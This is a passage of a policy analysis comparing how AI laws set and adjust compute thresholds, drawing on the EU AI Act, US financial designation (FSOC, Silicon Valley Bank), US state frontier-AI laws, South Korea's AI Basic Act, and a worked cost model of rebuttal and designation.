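The Commission's priorities for 2026 create a risk that neither side has emphasized. If the Commission raises the line from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, new models between those thresholds will fall outside the presumption. The safeguards would then apply to such a model only if it met the capability test or the Commission designated it. The criteria for designation are still vague, and the Commission has postponed work on them. It would be safer to specify the criteria before raising the line, or to do both at once. Otherwise, a developer with an efficient model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have an unclear duty instead of a clear one, and the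 Commission would bear the burden of persuasion.

### A line that follows the largest training run

Another way to update the threshold is to have it adjust automatically. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), who forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, also examined higher thresholds and ones that move over time. For a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they forecast 45 to 148 models by the same date. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore roughly halve the count, and the number of new models above it would still grow every year.

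They then tried a relative line that catches every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The median forecast was steady at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, or about 60 over the four years. The fixed line's figure of 103 to 306 is a total for all models up to the end of 2028. The relative line still catches far fewer models, but the gap is smaller than it looks when that total is compared with the annual figure.

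The table shows how such a line would move if the largest training run had used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, as Epoch AI estimated for Grok-3, and that figure quadrupled each year afterward.

| Early in | Largest run | Relative line | Fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2026 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 2027 | 7.4 × 10^27 | 7.4 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
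| 2028 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 2.9 × 10^27 | 10^25 |

A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be above the relative line in early 2025 but below it a year later. A relative line fits the Act's comparison with the most advanced models, but not the aim of covering every dangerous model.

The relative line also removes much political pressure, because nobody has to decide each year whether to spare a national champion. But it is less predictable. A developer can calculate its own compute but doesn't know how much its rivals use, and they have good reasons to keep that secret. If one company trained a wasteful model with 10^28 FLOP in 2026, the line would jump to 10^27 FLOP and no longer cover several competitors whose models hadn't changed.

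Regulators could deal with much of this by publishing the number once a year and basing it on, say, the third-largest run instead of the largest. They could also keep a model in the class until its developer shows that it no longer belongs there. Legislators would still have to choose the fraction, and a tenth has no special scientific basis. Lobbyists could argue over it just as they argue over 10^25, though probably less often.

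### Four versions of one designation power

FSOC's record shows that the way a designation power is applied can change even when the law does not. Since 2010, Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act has let FSOC designate a firm if its distress or activities "could pose a threat" to US financial stability. FSOC has rewritten its guidance on applying that test "in tandem with" changes of administration, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The first version dates from 2012, under the Obama administration, and the next three came under the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations.

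| | 2019 | 2023 | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities or firms first? | Activities | No fixed order | Activities |
| Cost-benefit test before designation? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does FSOC assess how likely distress is? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chance to cure the risk first? | No set step | No set step | FSOC names remedies and generally expects results within 180 days |
| What counts as a "threat"? | Severe damage to the wider economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the wider economy |

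Under an "activities-based" approach, FSOC looks for risky practices across a whole market and asks the existing regulators to deal with them, turning to a single firm only if that fails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this in ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) as a way to avoid singling out individual firms. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), adds that the existing regulators usually know more about the companies and products concerned. FSOC had dropped this order of steps in 2023 so that it could respond to a threat wherever it came from. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary and FSOC chair, said the guidance before 2023 had put inappropriate hurdles in the way of designation.

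Suppose a private lender would do serious damage if it failed but looks unlikely to fail. Under the 2023 guidance, FSOC could designate it based on the potential damage alone. Under the 2026 proposal, with the same statute and the same accounts, FSOC would first ask other regulators to act and then give the lender time to reduce the risk. It would designate the lender only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and the low chance of failure would make those benefits smaller.

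The 2026 proposal would also have FSOC treat impediments to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as a possible risk to financial stability. This addition could work against any designation. *Back to the Future* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, predicts that it will give firms more room to argue against intervention. The paper also predicts that regulators will shift attention from single firms to whole markets.

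The proposal doesn't appear to be final. On 15 July 2026, FSOC heard a summary of the public comments and said it would keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council voted on its budget and minutes at its next meeting, on 29 September, but mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore still seems to be in force, although the council has unanimously proposed replacing it.

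These reversals have affected the list of designated firms less than one might expect. FSOC designated no firms under either the 2019 or the 2023 guidance. Time may be part of the reason, since the Biden administration had about 14 months left when FSOC adopted the 2023 guidance, and MetLife's review had taken 17 months from Stage 3 to designation. A regulator will probably start few cases if it can't finish them before the next change of government.

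A final 2026 version would be somewhat harder to undo. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that FSOC would move its analytical methods into an appendix that it can't change without public notice and comment, whereas the 2023 methods are in a separate document that it can depart from more freely. A later council could still repeal the guidance, but until then a firm could hold FSOC to it in court, as MetLife did with earlier guidance. Only Congress can settle the criteria for longer. The Investment Company Institute, a fund industry group, welcomes the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and also asks the Senate to pass a bill on FSOC.

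### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

Congress has also moved a bright-line threshold and left regulators discretion below it. In 2010 it required stricter supervision for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained that this treated them like the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee to raise the threshold. His bank then had about $40 billion in assets and was growing towards the $50 billion mark.

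In 2018 Congress raised the line to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion if it thought this appropriate. It used that power lightly in 2019. Most banks in this range had a stress test only every second year and didn't have to meet the standard liquidity requirement, which is to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals.

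Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The Federal Reserve sorted banks by their average assets over four quarters and then gave them time to adapt, so the bank's first supervisory stress test would have come in 2024. Averaging makes it harder for a firm to avoid rules by temporarily reducing its assets, but it also delays the rules for a firm that grows fast.

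The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning. It had about $209 billion in assets, well above the old line but below the new one.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first and then the supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and to force the bank to fix them. He also concluded that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had made matters worse. The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

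Critics replied that the supervisors already had enough power. When the bank failed, supervisors had 31 open findings against it and hadn't pushed it hard enough to fix them, so a different threshold might have changed little. A rule designed for 30 days of withdrawals also wouldn't have covered a run in which depositors tried to withdraw most of the bank's deposits within two days. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that the review was the work of one board member and called for an independent review.

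Both sides have a point. Nobody can show that the old rules would have saved the bank, though under those rules a shortfall in December would have forced it to act months before the run. But the critics' main argument is also a reason to doubt that supervisors will use their discretion below a line. If they hesitated to use ordinary powers over problems they had already documented, they were unlikely to impose a set of stricter rules on their own initiative soon after Congress had signalled that it wanted fewer.

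Regulators changed direction after the failures. By November 2023 they were moving to apply similar heightened requirements to banks above $100 billion, according to the law firm Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023). Their main capital proposal was still unfinished when the administration changed in January 2025.

If the EU raises its compute line and relies on designation below it, its arrangement will resemble the Federal Reserve's for Silicon Valley Bank, but with less information. The Federal Reserve received regular financial reports from the bank, whereas the AI Office may not know that a model below the line exists. The AI Office would also have to designate that model soon after governments had campaigned to exempt others like it.

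### Has American trade pressure affected AI designations?

The American government has put pressure on the EU over its technology rules. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. American pressure may also have delayed the EU's code of practice for AI, which was expected by May 2025 but came out in July. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

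That evidence concerns the code, not the classification of models. No public document shows that the Commission dropped, delayed or softened an AI designation because of trade. But outsiders would have trouble detecting any such effect, because the Commission has published no designations below the compute line to compare against and developers' talks with the AI Office are confidential.

The delay in updating the threshold isn't evidence of American pressure either. A higher threshold would release models from duties, so a Commission that wanted to please the US government would have had reason to raise it quickly. The best-documented demands for a higher threshold came from France and Germany, and France's paper is dated the day of President Trump's second inauguration, before his administration had made any trade threats over the Act. European companies also lobbied. Caroli and Uuk mention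 a July 2025 letter in which 46 chief executives, calling themselves European "AI Champions", asked the EU to "stop the clock".

The AI Office has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, so American pressure hasn't stopped it from questioning the leading American developers. But such requests carry little political risk for the Commission. A contested designation of an American model below the line, or a large fine, would be a much harder test of its willingness to resist that pressure.

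## Comparison with fixed thresholds that allow no rebuttal

Three American states regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models using only fixed numerical thresholds. A developer that exceeds them must meet the duties and has no procedure for avoiding them by showing that its model is harmless. Officials can't extend the duties to a developer that falls short of the thresholds, even if its model is dangerous.

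California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to put such duties on large AI developers and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

### Two tests in three states

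All three laws use the same compute and revenue tests. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

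In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. A developer's status depends on training a model, whether or not it sells the model, so California avoids much of the EU's dispute about models that never leave the company.

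| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Who recommends changes | Department of Technology, yearly from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from January 2028 | The emergency management agency, yearly from January 2029 |
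| Who decides on them | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Release or addition case by case | No | No | No |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties without making them apply to be released from them. But revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its model is. If a start-up spends $2 billion of its investors' money, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has no customers yet, it has only the lighter duties, even if its model is the most capable in the world. If its revenue passes $500 million in March 2027, the heavier duties still don't start until January 2028.

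New York's original RAISE Act used a spending threshold. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The act also counted some models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models, so it could cover some small but capable models that a compute threshold would miss.

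Hochul complained that the bill would impose duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the bill's tests with California's. This made the law easier for developers that operate in both states to apply, but it also removed the rule on distilled models.

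### Who can change the numbers

An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. In the final version, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists this among the changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The opponents apparently preferred a fixed threshold to an official's discretion, at least when the official could use that discretion to cover more companies.

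The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than capability tests do, so the department will probably suggest new threshold numbers before a new kind of test.

New York's office can write rules to implement the law and can require additional reports. It could probably settle how developers should count compute. But the bill gives it no express power to change the figures or to name a company that falls below them.

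A developer can sometimes avoid a state duty for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its model is. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. All three laws also let a developer comply through an equivalent, state-approved federal rule. California and New York limit this to incident reporting. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits.

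The lack of a rebuttal option matters less when the duties are light. A company whose harmless model exceeds California's threshold mostly has to write and publish documents. Illinois requires a yearly audit, which is a larger burden, and a developer can't avoid it by showing that its model is two years behind the leading ones.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the 10^26 threshold today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Illinois requires one yearly audit per large company, however, so the number of audits should grow more slowly than the number of models.

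The states can cover models below the threshold only by passing a new law. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Passing such a law could take a long time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, a year before he signed SB 53.

### South Korea's three conditions

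South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP, but crossing that line isn't enough to trigger its safety duties. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by a Korean law firm, an AI system must meet three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP
- it applies cutting-edge AI technology
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

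The International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, lists the same conditions. A company whose AI system meets them must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks, set up a risk management system and report the results to the science minister.

The compute figure is therefore only a minimum. A developer below it can be confident that these duties don't apply, but a developer above it still has to guess what officials will regard as "cutting-edge" or "significant". The extra conditions should reduce false positives, but they also add false negatives, because a dangerous model is exempt if it fails any of the three. For example, a model that is very good at cyberattacks doesn't obviously affect fundamental rights until somebody misuses it.

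*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported on the day the law took effect that the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3 had already passed the compute threshold. The government must have doubted such estimates or thought the other two conditions excluded the model. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* criticises the government for narrowing the law's scope to the fewest possible entities.

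The penalties are small too. Jie puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,300, and says the government will impose one only if a company ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry has also promised no investigations or fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm.

The government can change the details of the test by decree. It amended the decree on 20 July 2026 to implement changes to the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The conditions above are those that applied from January.

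South Korea lets a company ask the science minister to confirm whether its product counts as "high-impact AI", a separate category that covers uses such as hiring and loan screening. Lawmakers elsewhere could offer a similar advance ruling to developers near a compute threshold. Developers would then know their status before they spent money on training, though officials would have to rely on forecasts.

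### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed in 2025 that the main trigger should depend on the company. Their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development each year, for example $1 billion.

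They share the concern that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. They also argue that many dangers depend on how the whole company behaves, so a rule about one finished model deals with them badly. For example, a company needs good security to prevent the theft of any of its models, and it can misuse or lose control of a model it never releases.

The table applies three tests to five invented companies.

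| Company | Revenue | AI research spending | Largest general-purpose model | EU compute line | California's heavier duties | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $30 billion | $20 billion | 10^27 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up without customers | None | $2 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small, efficient lab | $80 million | $150 million | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
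| Retailer with a shopping assistant | $40 billion | $50 million | 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Carmaker working on self-driving | $100 billion | $3 billion | None | No | No | Yes |

The spending test covers the start-up, which California's revenue test exempts. It also covers the carmaker, which has no general-purpose model, though lawmakers could fix that by counting only spending on such models. It misses the small lab, which its proponents would probably accept in order to leave small companies alone. But if the small lab's model is as capable as the leaders', the spending test produces the same false negative as a badly set compute threshold.

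A company's yearly budget changes less abruptly than the compute used for its next model, so both the company and the regulator can anticipate when the duties will apply. Supervisors can also get to know a company over several years, as bank supervisors do. However, accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and most AI companies keep those figures private. A test applied to the company also can't address outsiders who download its model and remove the safeguards.

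The state laws already combine the two approaches by basing their heavier duties on both a model's compute and a company's revenue. Requiring both covers fewer companies than either test would alone. A law that applied if either test was met would cover more, including the start-up.

### Where disputes go when rebuttal is closed

Companies still contest fixed thresholds that allow no rebuttal, but they have to do so on other grounds. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal content and other online risks, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission designates the services that reach the threshold. A company can't avoid designation by showing that its service is harmless. The designation ends only if the service stays below the threshold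 for a year, as happened to the adult site Stripchat in 2025.

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, contested how its users were counted. It sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, and only hosting other sellers makes it a platform under the Act. The site had about 83 million monthly users. Zalando multiplied this by the share of sales that came from other sellers, about 37%, and got roughly 31 million, well below the threshold.

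The EU General Court rejected that method on 3 September 2025. A customer who buys only Zalando's own shoes may still have looked at other sellers' offers, and Zalando couldn't tell which of its users had done so. The court therefore let the Commission count all 83 million users. Although the Act has no rebuttable presumption about risk, the court in effect presumed that every user had seen other sellers' offers and left Zalando to prove otherwise.

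Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that online marketplaces don't pose the systemic risks the Act is meant to address, and that the extra duties violated its freedom to conduct a business and its right to equal treatment. The court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It held that lawmakers have broad discretion and could reasonably expect a marketplace with that many users to pose systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products.

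Under the AI Act, a developer could make a similar low-risk argument about its own model. Amazon had to show that lawmakers had no right to set the threshold where they did, which is much harder. Both companies said they would appeal. Each case had taken more than two years, during which the designation stayed in force.

Uncertainty about how to count users can also hurt the regulator. The Commission charges the designated companies a yearly supervision fee that depends partly on their user numbers. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the decisions in effect temporarily so that the Commission could correct this.

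The threshold of 45 million users could soon apply to an AI service. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, up from about 41 million in the six months to March. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. That is far above the threshold, but a chatbot that sometimes searches the web doesn't fit neatly into either of the Act's categories, search engines and platforms that spread their users' content. The Commission also has to decide whether to count everyone who uses ChatGPT or only those who use its search function.

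The American state laws leave similar questions open. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^23 of its own. The laws count the original training run and later modifications together, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", which suggests that the company counts only its own 10^23. Illinois omits that phrase, so the answer there is less clear. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data aren't public, but none of the three state laws specifies whether to count it.

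Opponents can also challenge the state laws as a whole. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. A developer with a harmless model might support such a challenge because it cannot seek an exemption for that model alone.

### Four designs in an invented example

A small calculation with invented figures can show what rebuttal and designation each contribute. Of 20 models, ten are above a compute threshold and ten are below it. Seven of those above the threshold warrant the duties, as do two of those below.

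Suppose society loses 1 unit from each unneeded duty, 10 from each dangerous model that escapes the duties, and 0.3 from each review. Reviews are correct 90% of the time. If the law allows rebuttal, five developers above the threshold seek release from the duties, three with harmless models and two with dangerous ones.

| Design | Reviews | Unneeded duties | Missed models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
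| Fixed line | None | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 23 |
| Line with rebuttal | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 | (2 + 2 × 0.1) × 10 = 22 | 23.8 |
| Line with rebuttal and designation | 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 | (3 + 8) × 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 | (2 + 2) × 0.1 × 10 = 4 | 9.6 |
| Case-by-case review of all 20 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 11 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 | 9 × 0.1 × 10 = 9 | 16.1 |

A fixed line imposes unneeded duties on the three harmless models above it and no duties on the two dangerous ones below it. If the law adds rebuttal, reviewers correctly release 2.7 of the three harmless models on average, which reduces the total loss by 2.7. But the five reviews add 1.5 to the loss, and reviewers wrongly release 0.2 of the two dangerous models, which adds 2. Rebuttal therefore increases the total loss by 0.8.

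Whether rebuttal is worthwhile depends on the cost of a missed model. If that cost is M, the fixed line costs 3 + 2M. The line with rebuttal costs 1.5 + 0.3 + 2.2M, or 1.8 + 2.2M. Rebuttal is cheaper when

1.8 + 2.2M < 3 + 2M

0.2M < 1.2

M < 6

So rebuttal alone improves on this fixed threshold only if missing a dangerous model is less than six times as harmful as imposing an unneeded duty. That may well be true for a browser, but it is less plausible for a model that could help somebody attack a power grid.

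The burden of persuasion can change the result. Suppose that under a stricter standard of proof, reviewers release only 70% of the harmless models and 2% of the dangerous ones. Unneeded duties then add 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the total, and wrongly released models add 2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.4. Including 1.5 for reviews and 20 for the two models below the line, the total is 22.8, slightly better than the fixed line's 23. When missed models do great harm, a strict standard can make rebuttal worth having, even though some harmless models stay under the duties.

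Most of the improvement comes from designation. In the third design, the regulator reviews all ten models below the line and catches 1.8 of the two dangerous ones on average, which brings the total to 9.6. If it reviews a random half of those models, the total is 16.7. If it has the power but never uses it, the total stays at 23.8. As far as the public record shows, the Commission has not designated any AI model below its line, so the AI Act is for now closer to 23.8 than to 9.6.

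Even a willing regulator couldn't review every model below a real compute line. In the example, one model in five below the line is dangerous. If p is the share of dangerous models, the expected loss per model is 10p without a review and 0.3 + p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.9p, with one. A review is therefore worthwhile only if p is above about 4.4%. Thousands of models are below the EU's line and few are likely to be dangerous, so the regulator needs an easy way to choose which to study, such as benchmark scores or the scientific panel's alerts.

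Reviewing all 20 models costs 16.1, compared with 9.6 for the third design, because it reopens five undisputed cases. These five models are above the line and all warrant the duties. Reviewing them costs 1.5, and reviewers wrongly exempt half a model on average, which costs another 5. Together these account for the difference of 6.5.

### If reviews are more or less accurate

The results depend heavily on how often reviewers are right.

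| Accuracy of reviews | Fixed line | With rebuttal | With rebuttal and designation | All 20 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 95% | 23 | 22.7 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| 90% | 23 | 23.8 | 9.6 | 16.1 |
| 80% | 23 | 26.1 | 14.7 | 26.2 |
| 70% | 23 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 36.3 |

Rebuttal alone does better than the fixed threshold only when reviews are more than about 93.5% accurate. Reviewing every model does better above about 83% accuracy. Combining rebuttal with designation does better above about 64%, because the fixed threshold always misses the two dangerous models below it, while even poor reviews catch some of them.

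Nobody knows how accurate reviews of AI models are. After a 17-month review, MetLife and FSOC still disagreed about whether the insurer should be designated. If accuracy is closer to 70% than 90%, regulators should be much more hesitant to release models from safeguards than to designate them.

### Delay, lobbying, avoidance and planning

The calculation treats every review as instant. Suppose instead that designating a model takes half of its useful life, and that the harm is spread evenly over that life. The regulator then prevents only half the harm from the 1.8 dangerous models it catches, which adds 9 to the total. Models designated by mistake are subject to the duties for half as long, which subtracts 0.4. The total for the third design rises from 9.6 to 18.2, and it loses most of its advantage over a fixed line.

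Lobbying makes errors less random. If pressure from developers and governments raised the chance of releasing each of the two dangerous models from 10% to 50%, the expected loss would rise by 2 × 0.4 × 10 = 8. A fixed threshold gives lobbyists fewer decisions to influence, but each decision affects more companies. When California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, it relieved every company between the two figures of the heavier duties at once.

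Avoidance raises the total more under a fixed line than under designation. If the developer of one additional dangerous model trims its training run to stay just under the line, the fixed line's total rises from 23 to 33. With designation, the total rises only from 9.6 to 10.9, because the regulator reviews that model too and usually catches it. The designation figure assumes that the regulator knows the model exists.

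A designation power creates planning costs even for developers who never face a review, because those below the threshold are less sure whether the safeguards will apply to them. The total cost grows with the number of these developers, as in Kaplow's account of standards. In the example, designation saves 14.2. If a thousand developers each spent 0.02 on working out whether the regulator might designate them, they would spend 20 in total, which is more than the saving. Clear criteria could reduce that figure a lot.
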